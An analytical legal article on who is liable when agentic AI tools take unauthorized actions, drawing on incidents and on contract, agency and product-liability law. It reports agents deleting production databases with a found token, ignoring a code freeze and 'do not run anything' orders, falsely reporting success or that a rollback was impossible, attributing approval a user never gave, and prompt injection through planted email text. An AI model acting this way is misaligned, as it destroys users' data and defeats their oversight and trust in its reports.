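# Who bears responsibility for unauthorized actions taken by agentic software tools

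## What counts as an unauthorized action, and what can cause it

An agentic software tool, or agent, is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out steps on a computer toward a goal a person has set. Unlike a chatbot, which answers questions with text, an agent can run commands, edit files, log in to services and spend money, often taking many steps in a row with nobody watching.

Sometimes an agent does something nobody wanted, such as deleting a company's records, buying a ticket its user had only asked about, or copying files from a stranger's server. If somebody loses money as a result, the program cannot be sued or pay compensation. The loss must then fall on the company that built the agent, the one that trained its model, the one that deployed it, the person who gave the order, or the victim, who bears it if nobody else does. No single US statute determines who is responsible.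 Courts have to apply older rules on contracts, faulty products, computer crime and payments, and the result depends heavily on what went wrong inside the tool.

### From a model's output to a deleted file

A language model produces text and can't delete anything on its own. To make an agent, a company wraps the model in a program that gives it the user's goal, relevant files, web pages or messages, and a list of tools such as a command line or a browser. When the model's output is a request to use a tool, the program checks the request, runs it if the check allows, and feeds the result back to the model for the next step. This repeats until the model outputs a message that the task is done, which can be false. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which twenty researchers tried to break a group of live agents. In several cases, an agent's report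 of success contradicted the actual state of the computer.

The check in the middle of the loop matters most for liability. In Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, the user can write three types of rules for this check: "deny" blocks a tool, "ask" makes the program stop for confirmation, and "allow" lets the tool run unprompted. According to Anthropic's documentation, the program tries them in that order and applies the first rule that matches. If a user allows file commands in general but denies the one that removes files, the program therefore still blocks that command.

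Anthropic also states there that the program, not the model, enforces the permission rules, a distinction many users miss. An instruction typed into the prompt, such as "never delete anything", influences what the model attempts but doesn't change what the program allows. The model usually follows such an instruction, but a deny rule blocks the action even when the model attempts it.

Once a request has passed the check, the tool normally runs with the user's own credentials. These may be a password, an open login session, or an API token, which is a string of characters that a program sends to prove it may act for an account. The receiving computer tests whether the token is valid, but it usually cannot detect whether a person, an old script or an agent sent it.

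Nearly every link in this chain has a company or a person behind it. The *model developer* trained the AI model. The *toolmaker* supplies the program around the model, including its permission checks and connections. Anthropic is both for Claude Code, but a toolmaker can also build on another company's model. A *deployer* is a business that uses an agent in its own operations or offers it to customers. The *user* is the person or firm whose instructions the agent acts on, so a firm that runs an agent in-house is both deployer and user. The *host* is the company whose computers carry out the final command. A *third party* is anyone harmed who has no contract with the toolmaker and did not use the agent. Lawyers also use "agent" in an older sense, to mean a person who acts for another, such as a broker who signs for a client. That person is a "legal agent" here.

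### The PocketOS deletion

An incident in April 2026 involved all of these parties. PocketOS, a small company founded by Jer Crane, makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. Its programmers used Anysphere's coding agent, Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion of PocketOS's production data to April 24. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which he posted on X the next day, gives the fullest account of what happened.

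The agent was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it encountered a credential mismatch. The model's fix was to delete a storage volume at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's data. The agent needed a token to do this and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane writes that nobody there knew it could also delete volumes. The agent deleted the volume with a single command to Railway. The volume held the production database, the live one that customers depended on, and its backups were lost too because Railway stored them in the same place. The whole process took nine seconds, without a request for human approval at any point.

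On Saturday morning, people arrived to pick up rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a backup that was three months old, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. He was angry when he wrote his post, about thirty hours in, and Railway still hadn't told him whether it could recover anything. On Sunday, Crane announced that Railway's chief executive had stepped in and restored the data within thirty minutes, according to Leib's (2026) ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. The lasting harm was a ruined weekend, a lot of labor and strained relations with some customers, which cost real money but amount to a much smaller claim than three months of lost records.

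Railway conceded a good part of the criticism. In the company's public account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that a user who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, while the same deletion sent by a program took effect at once. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both routes and extended it to backups. Crane wrote that every Railway token was all-powerful. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, limited to one workspace or one project, but grants that the sign-up steps "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, was less apologetic. He described the event to ABC News as a "rogue customer AI" with a full-permission token calling an outdated part of the system, which makes both the agent and the token the customer's responsibility. Information Age quotes Crane's reply to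 people who said he had given the agent too much access: "Didn't give it access, it found it."

ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, and Live Science asked Anthropic. Neither outlet's story carries a reply.

Much of the press coverage focused instead on the agent's own explanation. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent apologetically replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system, had not checked, and had broken a rule against destructive commands. This reply, which Crane presents as a confession, is poor evidence of what caused the deletion. A model asked such a question generates a plausible explanation from the conversation so far, and, as Live Science notes, apologetic wording does not show that the system understood what it did. Railway's record of the command, the token's permissions and the text of the rules in force would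 all be more useful to a court.

### Unauthorized by whom?

When Crane complains that the deletion was unauthorized, he means that the user never consented. Nobody at PocketOS asked for it or approved it.

An agent can also exceed its instructions, which is close to acting without consent but not identical. Anthropic's *SDK Permissions* describes a mode in which the program approves every tool use without a prompt, and urges "extreme caution" with it. Someone who switches that mode on has loosely agreed to whatever the agent does next, but an agent that empties a mailbox when asked to tidy a spreadsheet has still gone far outside the job. Conversely, an agent can serve the user's goal without the user's consent. For example, a user might ask an agent to arrange a trip, expecting to approve the price before it pays, and the agent might book a suitable flight without asking.

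Permission from the owner of the computer or account that the action affects is separate from the user's permission. In the PocketOS deletion, "The request was authenticated," Abdelwahab wrote, and Railway's system honored it like any other. By every technical sign the host had permission to delete, but the customer had never meant to give it.

A reverse case from November 2026 also involves Railway. Waqas (2026), in *Railway Engineer Admits Running AI Agents Against Rival Cloud Platform*, reports that a Railway engineer admitted testing AI agents on Primcloud, a competitor. Primcloud's founder says the agents looked for customers' secrets and scanned its network, though no data was lost. The engineer chose to run agents on Primcloud, but a user's consent can't replace the owner's, whatever the engineer meant the agents to do.

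A valid credential proves that somebody once issued it, but it is little evidence that the current holder may use it for a particular purpose. How far computer-misuse law treats a working credential as permission is a hard question.

Who gave the order also matters. Shapira and colleagues distinguish an agent's owner, who set it up and controls its permissions, from "non-owners", who can only send it messages. Some agents in their study carried out non-owners' instructions anyway. So a toolmaker or user who answers a complaint with "someone told it to" explains very little without saying who gave the instruction.

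### Four causes, and why they come mixed

In a dispute with a toolmaker, the first cause to consider is a *tooling defect*, a fault in the software around the model, such as a confirmation step that fails to appear or a permission setting that the program ignores. Cursor's Plan Mode should limit the agent to reading and planning until the user approves the plan. In the Cursor support forum thread *AI implementing plans without acceptance*, a staff member confirmed a bug that made the agent start work without waiting for approval. The user had also reported that the AI attributed to them an approval they never typed, which the staff member called especially concerning. In another thread, *I can't believe this bug is back again*, a user reported that the program recorded a switch out of Plan Mode as rejected, then announced the switch anyway. Staff replied that they were already tracking this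 class of bug and could not give a date for a fix.

A third user, in *PLAN mode switches to AGENT mode without user input, causes extensive damage*, reported deleted files and almost fifty unwanted new ones after a half-finished plan ran by itself. The damage in these threads is known only from the users' accounts, but the toolmaker's staff acknowledged the bugs in the first two threads, and that written acknowledgment would help a claimant. Even an attentive user can't easily make up for a missing confirmation. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* concerns an alleged deletion by Claude Code, and at that pace a person who notices the first wrong file has already lost thousands.

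In other incidents the program works as designed but *the model makes a bad choice*. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent was to change nothing, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him that the deletion could not be rolled back. He tried anyway, and the rollback worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically keep test databases separate from live ones. Nothing enforced Lemkin's typed instruction, whereas this separation keeps live data out of reach whatever the model proposes. One could fairly say that a toolmaker has a design problem too if it knows models sometimes ignore instructions and provides no technical barrier. Product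 liability law determines whether that problem counts as a defect.

Toolmakers will naturally blame *a user's careless settings*. Fortune (2026) reported that the developer Alexey Grigorev lost data when Claude Code deleted it after he had removed safety checks that should have prevented the deletion. He said he hoped others would learn from his mistakes. According to Fortune, Claude Code lets users decide how often the agent checks back with them, and some programmers choose fewer interruptions to save time. But the toolmaker built that choice and sells the speed. One setting in Anthropic's guide automatically approves commands that move and delete files as well as file edits, which a hurried user might not expect from a mode for accepting edits. The user's share of the blame should depend on the default setting and how clear the warning was.

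The remaining cause is *an outsider's planted instructions*, which security researchers call prompt injection. The model receives the user's order and the content of a web page or email as one stream of text, and nothing reliably marks which parts are orders. If an attacker writes "forward the last ten messages to this address" in an email, the agent may do so when it reads the inbox. Shapira and colleagues tried attacks of this kind and also impersonated owners. Some attempts leaked private information or partly took over a system, and others failed. Their agents had unrestricted command-line access and could rewrite their own instruction files, which is looser than a careful business would allow. The study was designed to find single counterexamples, so it can't show how often such attacks succeed in ordinary use, but it does show that an attacker can succeed without touching the permission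 checks. Since the attacker is often impossible to find, the victim usually tries to hold responsible whoever left the agent exposed.

These causes combine because an unwanted act must pass several points before it does harm. The model has to propose it, the check has to let it through, the credential has to work and the host has to execute it. When harm occurs, more than one of these points has usually failed.

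It can even be unclear which cause one is looking at. In December 2025 a Cursor user posted *Catastrophic damage and chaos IN PLAN MODE* to the same forum. The agent had deleted about seventy tracked files. Told "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", it acknowledged the order and went on to kill running processes, much of this with Plan Mode on. According to the post, Plan Mode put a sentence in front of the model forbidding edits. If Plan Mode was only that sentence, the model disobeyed and the program did nothing unexpected. If the program was also meant to block such commands, the program failed. Cursor's staff called it "a critical bug in Plan Mode constraint enforcement", which points to the program. (The agent itself wrote most of the incident report, at the user's request, so the details deserve the same caution as the PocketOS confession.)

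The PocketOS case is messier still because several parties contributed to the loss. The model proposed a deletion that nobody wanted. Cursor's program let the command run, although Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as describing guardrails that can stop actions destructive to production systems. PocketOS had left a powerful token in a file. Railway had issued a token with more power than the job needed, and it carried out the deletion without a delay. If any one of these had been different, the data would probably have survived. Railway's share was a weakness in the system the agent acted on, not in the agent itself, so it isn't a tooling defect in the sense above. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway and put off the question of Anthropic's responsibility, but a court would have to address it if he sued all three.

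### Three invented cases

Real incidents come with disputed facts. The following three are invented, so the facts hold still while the legal rules change.

In the DELETION case, a ten-person firm uses a coding agent whose toolmaker promises a confirmation step before any destructive command. The firm leaves that setting on, but a bug skips the step and the agent deletes the firm's database. The firm loses $75,000, and one of its customers, which has never dealt with the toolmaker, loses $25,000. The firm did not consent to the deletion. The tooling was plainly defective, though the bug would not have mattered if the model had not proposed the deletion.

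A consumer uses a shopping agent that comes with a promise that it will ask before buying anything, but it buys a non-refundable $900 ticket without asking. The seller received what looked like an ordinary order and did nothing wrong, so only the consumer's permission is missing.

A user tells an agent to fetch a report, and the agent uses a credential it has found to get into another company's server and copy files from it. The user said nothing about getting the report this way, and the other company didn't agree to any of it. The model's choice is the obvious cause, but a toolmaker could also have built a check to stop the agent from using credentials that nobody had given it.

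A person who wants compensation for such harm needs a legal ground, and there are four main kinds. A contract claim is for a broken promise, and generally only the parties to the contract can bring one. The firm in DELETION and the consumer in PURCHASE both have contracts with their toolmakers, usually on terms the toolmaker wrote to limit its liability. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. It needs no contract, but the claimant must show what a careful company or user would have done differently. Strict liability is liability for harm without proof that the defendant was careless. Its best-known form covers defective products, where the claimant must prove the defect and the harm it caused, and the maker cannot escape liability by showing that it took reasonable care. A statute can also create a claim, as computer-misuse laws do for the company in ENTRY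 and payment laws may for the consumer in PURCHASE. The customer who lost $25,000 in DELETION has no contract with the toolmaker and no obvious statute to use, so a claim against the toolmaker would have to be for negligence or strict liability.

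## Attribution: when the act of a program counts as the act of a person

A contract requires two parties, and a program cannot be one of them, so when an agent places an order, the legal question is whose order it was. *Attribution* is the legal rule that treats a program's act as that of a particular person or company. In PURCHASE, the seller can normally keep the $900 if the order counts as the consumer's own, but has to return it if the order counts as nobody's, because then there was no sale.

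Attribution doesn't determine who ultimately bears the loss. A consumer who has to honor a purchase made by a program may still recover the price from the toolmaker whose confirmation step failed.

### Software as an instrument

The Restatement (Third) of Agency, published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practicing lawyers, summarizes court-made rules on legal agents. American judges are not bound by it, but they take much of their law on the subject from it. Under comment e to section 1.04, a program can be neither a legal agent nor a *principal*, the person a legal agent acts for, because both roles require someone who can hold rights and owe duties. "At present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them," the drafters wrote. A malfunction therefore has the same consequences for the user as the malfunction of any other instrument,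 even if neither the user nor the designer anticipated it.

Comment e classes the agent as an instrument, like a car, but people aren't responsible for everything their instruments do. If the brakes of a well-kept car fail without warning, the driver usually wasn't careless, and an injured pedestrian has to seek compensation from the manufacturer. Responsibility for what the agent does therefore still depends on the ordinary law of contracts and accidents.

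The law of legal agents has developed rules for how far a helper may go, a question that software agents raise constantly. *Actual authority* is the power to act that the principal has given the legal agent, including whatever the legal agent reasonably understands the task to need. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, give the example of someone told to send a document by overnight mail, who may choose the carrier because the principal didn't name one. *Apparent authority* exists when an outsider reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that the legal agent may act. A company that puts a sales assistant on its website invites customers to believe that the assistant's offers are the company's. Under *ratification*, a principal who knowingly accepts the benefit of an unauthorized act may have to treat it as authorized from the start.

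Riedl and Desai accept that software is not a legal agent, because it doesn't agree to act under the principal's control or face liability for misbehaving, as a human agent does. They would still borrow the rules of agency law by analogy, because nobody can list in advance everything an agent should and shouldn't do, and agency law has long dealt with that gap. They mention a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43. An order to buy groceries might imply "at the best price", but during a bird-flu shortage it is hard to tell whether the agent should pay more or leave the eggs out. The instrument rule doesn't help here, because an instrument such as a hammer has no instructions to exceed. It is at least right to ask what a reasonable helper would have understood.

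A court could infer an agent's authority from its configuration. FKKS, a US law firm, suggested in a June 2026 post that an explicit command or setting may be evidence of express authority, and that a user who has repeatedly let the agent do a type of task may have implicitly authorized it. On that view, the consumer in PURCHASE is in a strong position, because the agent came with a promise to ask before buying and had no authority to buy until it did.

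The analogy with a human agent works fairly well for judging how far a program exceeded its authority, but badly for finding someone to pay. In Riedl and Desai's mail example, a helper with a limit of $100 spends $150 and has to pay the extra $50. An outsider who deals with someone who had no authority at all can usually sue that person too, for having claimed it. Both remedies require a human agent who can be held liable. When the agent is a program, the loss falls on the user or the seller, who did least to cause it, unless a court holds the toolmaker liable instead.

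### Machines that made deals

Courts were treating automated systems as instruments long before language models existed. An early American example is *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Alfred E. Bockhorst* (1972), a car insurance dispute decided by the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit. Bockhorst had let his policy lapse. At about 12:45 a.m. on October 4, 1969, he was in an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he mailed a premium to State Farm's local representative and told him about the accident. The representative forwarded the check without mentioning the accident, and State Farm's computer reinstated the policy as of 12:01 a.m. that day, before the accident.

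State Farm argued that it had never decided to cover Bockhorst and that a computer had reinstated his policy automatically. The court rejected this argument and let the policy stand, writing, "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault." But the case is about waiver, the deliberate surrender of a known right, and State Farm's claims staff knew about the accident four days before the reinstatement notice went out, so they could have stopped it. The court didn't have to decide what happens when a program does something that nobody at the company knew enough to prevent.

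Lord Denning reached a similar result in the England and Wales Court of Appeal's *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking Ltd* (1970). Francis Thornton drove up to the unattended entrance of a parking garage, where a machine issued him a ticket, and he was badly hurt when he came back for his car. The ticket referred to conditions posted inside, which excluded liability for injuries. Denning reasoned that the garage made its offer by holding the machine out as ready for business and that Thornton accepted by driving in, so the conditions came too late. On this view, a company can make a contract through a machine with a customer it has never heard of. The other two judges agreed that Thornton should win, because the garage had not given fair notice of so harsh a condition, but they did not decide when the contract was made. Denning's analysis was therefore his alone, and it concerned a machine that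 did only one thing.

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered trades made by programs on both sides. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also placed most of the standing orders that kept its market liquid. In April 2017 it changed some passwords and forgot to update the program that placed those orders, so the market thinned out. The exchange's software then calculated that two customers trading with borrowed funds could no longer cover their loans, and it automatically bought ether for them at the best available price. The sell offers came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether when the market was empty, roughly 250 times the going rate of about 0.04. Thirteen trades at about that price moved some 3,092 bitcoin into B2C2's account before Quoine noticed and canceled the trades, and B2C2 sued over the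 cancellation.

The court held that the trades were binding contracts and that Quoine had no right to undo them. Quoine's main defense was unilateral mistake, which can release a party who was wrong about a term of the contract if the other side knew of the error. Because nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, the majority considered what the programmer, Maxime Boonen, knew and intended from the time he wrote the program until the contracts formed. It asked whether he had set the fallback price knowing that only a mistaken trader would ever accept it, and meaning to profit from that. The trial judge had found that he set it mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and that he thought such trades unlikely, so the defense failed. It also failed because the two customers had been wrong about how the exchange would work, which was not a term of their contracts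 with B2C2.

One of the five judges, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have allowed the trades to be undone because any trader looking at those prices would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. His view seems the more natural response to a price 250 times too high, though it requires asking what a human would have thought had one been present.

The majority's method is hard to apply to agents. B2C2's program was deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output, and the court called this significant. Working back from the output to the programmer's intention makes sense when the programmer chose the number, but nobody at a toolmaker or a model developer chose the ticket in PURCHASE. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* is about the harder case where the program's answers can vary and no human is in the loop.

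The best-known decision about an AI system is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim heard by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares, and it replied that a traveler could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Air Canada's actual policy didn't allow applications after travel. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its agents, servants or representatives said, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" and called it "a remarkable submission". (The "separate legal entity" phrase is the tribunal's reading of the argument, although people often repeat it as Air Canada's own words.) The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the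 airline was responsible for the information there. It awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

The result in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* is surely right, but the case is a weak precedent. Hedley (2024), introducing it to a mailing list of lawyers, called it "a low-level decision" that analyzed the problem rather superficially. Moffatt had no lawyer, and Air Canada never produced the contract terms it relied on. The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information that someone relies on. Because it found that Air Canada itself had failed to take reasonable care, it did not need to treat the chatbot's words as a binding promise.

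In *State Farm*, *Thornton* and *Moffatt*, a business had set up a machine to deal with the public and then tried to disown what the machine did. A consumer who installs someone else's shopping agent is in a very different position. The two customers in *Quoine* are closer to that consumer because another company's faulty system traded for them, but they had joined an exchange whose rules provided for automatic trades. None of the four decisions covers a bug that overrode a limit the user relied on.

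### When the vendor is the legal agent

A company that supplies a program can be a legal agent, even though the program itself can't. This is a central issue in *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal lawsuit in California. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley and the other plaintiffs allege that it discriminated by race, sex, age and disability. They weren't seeking jobs at Workday itself, so they needed another legal basis for suing it. Federal employment discrimination statutes provide one because they cover an employer's agents as well as the employer.

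In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that employers had handed Workday part of their traditional hiring role, rejecting some applicants and advancing others. FKKS summarizes her reasoning as holding that the tools could function as the employer's agent, but the defendant is Workday itself. The theory is compatible with the instrument rule because a company can agree to act for someone and can pay damages.

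The theory has not yet gone to trial. On June 22, 2026, Lin mostly refused to dismiss recent additions to the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). On November 10, Workday asked the court not to let applicants sue as a class and to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that it is "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", that each customer switches on and configures the features, and that the court could judge agency only job by job. The hearing is set for March 9, 2027.

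Toolmakers often answer complaints with the configuration argument that Workday made. It has some force when the software mechanically applies a customer's criteria, because the vendor then looks like a supplier of instruments. But a vendor looks more like a recruiter if its software makes the selection, and agents are mostly closer to this second case.

For PURCHASE, this suggests a claim against the toolmaker that is easy to overlook under the instrument rule. A toolmaker that runs a service that shops for people might be the consumer's legal agent, as a human buyer would be. It would then have to stay within its authority, pay for overspending, and put the consumer's interests ahead of its own. Riedl and Desai imagine a software agent that finds an item at $425 but buys it at $450 because its maker has a deal with the seller. A human buyer who did that would break the duty of loyalty.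 But *Mobley* rests on the wording of discrimination statutes, and a court could accept the theory there and still treat an ordinary shopping tool as a product. The consumer would have to show that the toolmaker agreed to act on their behalf and under their control, not just that it sold them software.

### What the statutes add

Around 2000, legislatures dealt with contracts made by programs, amid concern that courts might refuse to recognize them. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999 that nearly every US state has adopted, calls a program that acts without human review an "electronic agent". The name is unfortunate because the drafters' comments describe such a program as a tool of the person who uses it.

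Section 9 attributes an electronic record, such as an order, to a person if it was that person's act. This can be proved in any manner, for instance by showing that a security procedure reliably identified the sender. According to the drafters' comments, a person's acts include those of their electronic agent. But the effect of an attributed record depends on the context and circumstances in which it was created, including any agreement between the parties, so an order attributed to a buyer may not have every effect the seller wants.

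Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew about it or reviewed its terms. An individual can also form one with a company's electronic agent. The section removes the objection that nobody was there to agree. It doesn't make every exchange between programs a contract, and other law still determines the terms.

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 is more limited. A court may not deny a contract effect *solely* because an electronic agent took part in making it, so long as the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act doesn't settle when an action is attributable, so a seller who cites it against the consumer in PURCHASE is assuming the point in dispute.

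UETA's drafters wrote for programs that work within preset instructions. They noted that artificial intelligence might one day produce electronic agents able to act autonomously, and that courts could then interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly. This gives judges room to include AI agents, but no guidance on what to do when such an agent goes beyond its user's wishes.

The only real exception is section 10, which helps an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent. Suppose a shopper types 11 instead of 1 and the store's program completes the order without offering a chance to correct it. The shopper can avoid the order by promptly telling the store about the error, following its reasonable instructions to return or destroy the goods, and taking no benefit from them. The store can't remove this right by contract.

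The wording of section 10 suggests that it does not help a person whose own agent errs, because the individual must have made the error, and in PURCHASE the consumer did nothing at all. There is still a decent argument that it does help. If the seller relies on section 9 to treat the agent's acts as the consumer's, then the agent's errors should be the consumer's too, and the seller's checkout program is certainly someone else's electronic agent.

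Even if a court accepted that, the consumer would probably lose on the next condition, because most online checkouts show a summary page before the final click. The seller would argue that this page gave an opportunity to correct the error and that the consumer's agent clicked through it. Where section 10's special rights don't apply, the section leaves the matter to the ordinary law of mistake and the parties' contract.

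A newer international text, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, addresses unexpected actions more directly. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which drafts model statutes for countries to adopt, completed it in 2024. It has no force until a legislature enacts it. Under its rule, even when an automated system's action counts as one party's, the other party can't rely on it if the first party could not reasonably have expected the action and the other party knew or should have known that. This test is sensible for agents because it depends on what each side could expect and doesn't require deciding what the program intended. It would protect a consumer whose agent offers $90,000 for a $900 ticket. It would do little for the consumer in PURCHASE, because an ordinary order at the ordinary price gives the seller no warning.

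### California's ban on blaming the AI

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" artificial intelligence that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue in defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rule, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, has been in force since January 2026.

It isn't clear that anyone was winning with this defense. The California Senate Judiciary Committee, in its bill analysis *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), cited *Moffatt* as an attempt but knew of no successful example. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its own analysis, also titled *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), doubted that the defense would have worked in California. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, the bill's author, called it "a simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*.

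The trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce worried that courts would read the bill as barring any evidence about the AI, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The version that both committees analyzed did not address this concern. The final law lets a defendant raise any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability, and present evidence of anyone else's comparative fault, meaning their share of the blame.

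That addition narrows the law considerably. While the bill was pending, the Assembly committee quoted another committee's view that defendants might argue an AI had acted unforeseeably, "a contention this bill seeks to foreclose". Under the final text, a defendant can't argue that the agent decided by itself, but can still offer evidence that no company, however careful, could have foreseen what the AI would do. Lawyers will put a lot of effort into recasting the barred argument as the permitted one.

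Section 1714.46 does not determine who is liable either. In DELETION, it stops the toolmaker from blaming the model as an independent actor. The toolmaker can still argue that the firm should have kept better backups, and the firm still has to prove a broken promise, a defect or a lack of care. In ENTRY, the law covers both the user, who "used" the agent, and the toolmaker that developed it, without distinguishing between them. The Assembly committee acknowledged that the question in any such lawsuit is which humans, or corporations owned by humans, should bear responsibility.

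### Does the consumer owe the seller for the ticket?

In PURCHASE, the seller argues that the tool's acts are the user's because the user chose the tool. This argument combines three claims, some stronger than others.

The consumer chose the tool, but that doesn't fully support the seller's case, because the tool was supposed to ask before buying anything. The consumer let it search for tickets and propose one, but kept the power to buy. The seller's reply is that it never saw this arrangement. It saw only an order from the consumer's account with a valid means of payment, and the consumer had put both within the agent's reach.

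*Whoever chooses a tool is responsible for what it does.* Comment e and UETA support this rule, at least as a starting point. Nineteenth-century courts faced a similar problem when telegraph companies garbled messages, and they disagreed. In *Ayer v. Western Union* (1887), a lumber dealer in Maine offered laths at "two ten" and the company delivered the message without the "ten". The court held the dealer to the lower price, because the person who chooses the telegraph should bear the risk of its errors as against an innocent recipient, and let the dealer recover the difference from Western Union. An English court had sided with the sender in *Henkel v Pape* (1870). A buyer wired for three rifles, a clerk's error changed "three" to "the", and the seller shipped fifty. The buyer had to pay for only three, because he had authorized the telegraph office to send only the message he gave it.

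The English decision is closer to what the consumer agreed to. The American one is easier on people who receive orders and cannot check how those orders came about. I think its main advantage is that it puts the first loss on the person who has a contract with the company at fault.

UETA does not automatically make an attributed order a binding contract, so the consumer could still plead mistake. In general, American courts release a party from a one-sided mistake only if the other side caused it or had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the deal would be unconscionable. The consumer would have difficulty meeting any of these conditions for a $900 ticket sold at its normal price.

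*Quoine* works against the consumer here. The majority imagined that B tells A a falsehood, and that A then accepts an offer from C, who knew nothing about it. A's contract with C stands. If A is the consumer, B the toolmaker and C the seller, the seller wins. The consumer can reply that the traders in *Quoine* had chosen "not to bargain for a right to review, confirm or invalidate" the trades their programs made, a point the majority stressed. The consumer wanted that right and was promised it, but by the toolmaker, and the seller was not a party to that promise.

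On these facts the seller probably keeps the money. FKKS is right that the law on when a consumer's agent binds the consumer is unsettled, and a court that took the English view of the telegraph could decide otherwise. Small changes in the facts would also help the consumer. If the agent had identified itself to the seller as software and sent the order without the approval signal that the seller normally receives, the seller would have had a reason to ask. An absurd price would do the same. (Whether a seller may shut such agents out altogether, the dispute in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, is a matter of computer-misuse law.)

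A consumer who discovers the purchase and takes the flight anyway has very likely ratified it. Objecting at once preserves the argument against the seller and any right to a refund from the bank or card issuer, and it gives the consumer a much clearer claim against the toolmaker for the $900.

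## Defect: product liability for agent software in the United States

The skipped confirmation step in DELETION is a very clear software fault. The firm could sue the toolmaker under product liability, the form of strict liability that covers defective products. To win, it must prove that the agent is a product, that the agent was defective when the toolmaker supplied it, that the defect caused the loss, and that product liability covers that kind of loss. The firm has good arguments on the first three points but could fail on the fourth, because it lost only data and money.

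Each state has its own product liability law. Many courts start from the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a 1998 summary by the American Law Institute. Others use its 1965 predecessor or their own tests.

### Is an agent a product?

Section 19 of the 1998 Restatement defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as electricity, count if they are distributed and used in much the same way, but services don't. A program delivered over the internet is intangible, so a claimant has to argue that it is distributed and used much like tangible property.

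Courts were long reluctant to treat software as a product, and McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) still describe the view that it isn't one as the prevailing theory. One reason is that judges don't want to impose strict liability on ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who had picked mushrooms using an encyclopedia became so ill that they needed liver transplants. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that the book's contents were not a product, partly because authors might stop publishing if they were liable for every error. But the judges distinguished aeronautical charts, which pilots use as tools, and remarked that software might also be a product if it fails to yield the result for which it was designed. That remark did not decide the case, but it fits agent software that skips a confirmation step fairly well.

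Other judges have treated software as a service rather than a product. A California trial court took this view of Facebook in *Jacobs v. Meta Platforms* (2023) because the platform connects its users. The same year, a federal court handling a large group of lawsuits over social media addiction rejected that approach. It asked whether each challenged feature resembled a tangible product, instead of classifying each platform as a whole.

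*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) brought the feature-by-feature approach to generative AI. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself after long exchanges with chatbots on Character A.I., an app whose users talk to invented characters. She sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. The company argued that its app was a service. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court for the Middle District of Florida, let most of the case go ahead.

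Conway separated what the characters said, including sexual remarks, from how the company had built the app. Garcia complained that the app didn't confirm users' ages, had no reporting mechanism and gave users no way to exclude indecent content. Conway held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She drew on *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), in which a man hit by a Lyft driver claimed that Lyft's app had distracted the driver, and a Florida trial court treated the app as a product.

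Lawyers disagree about how much *Garcia* resolved. According to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, whether the chatbot was a product remained open. That is hard to reconcile with Conway's wording, though she was ruling on a motion to dismiss, where a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true. She later refused to certify an immediate appeal, and the parties settled before any court reached the merits. The decision is therefore one trial judge's reading of Florida law, which no other court has to follow.

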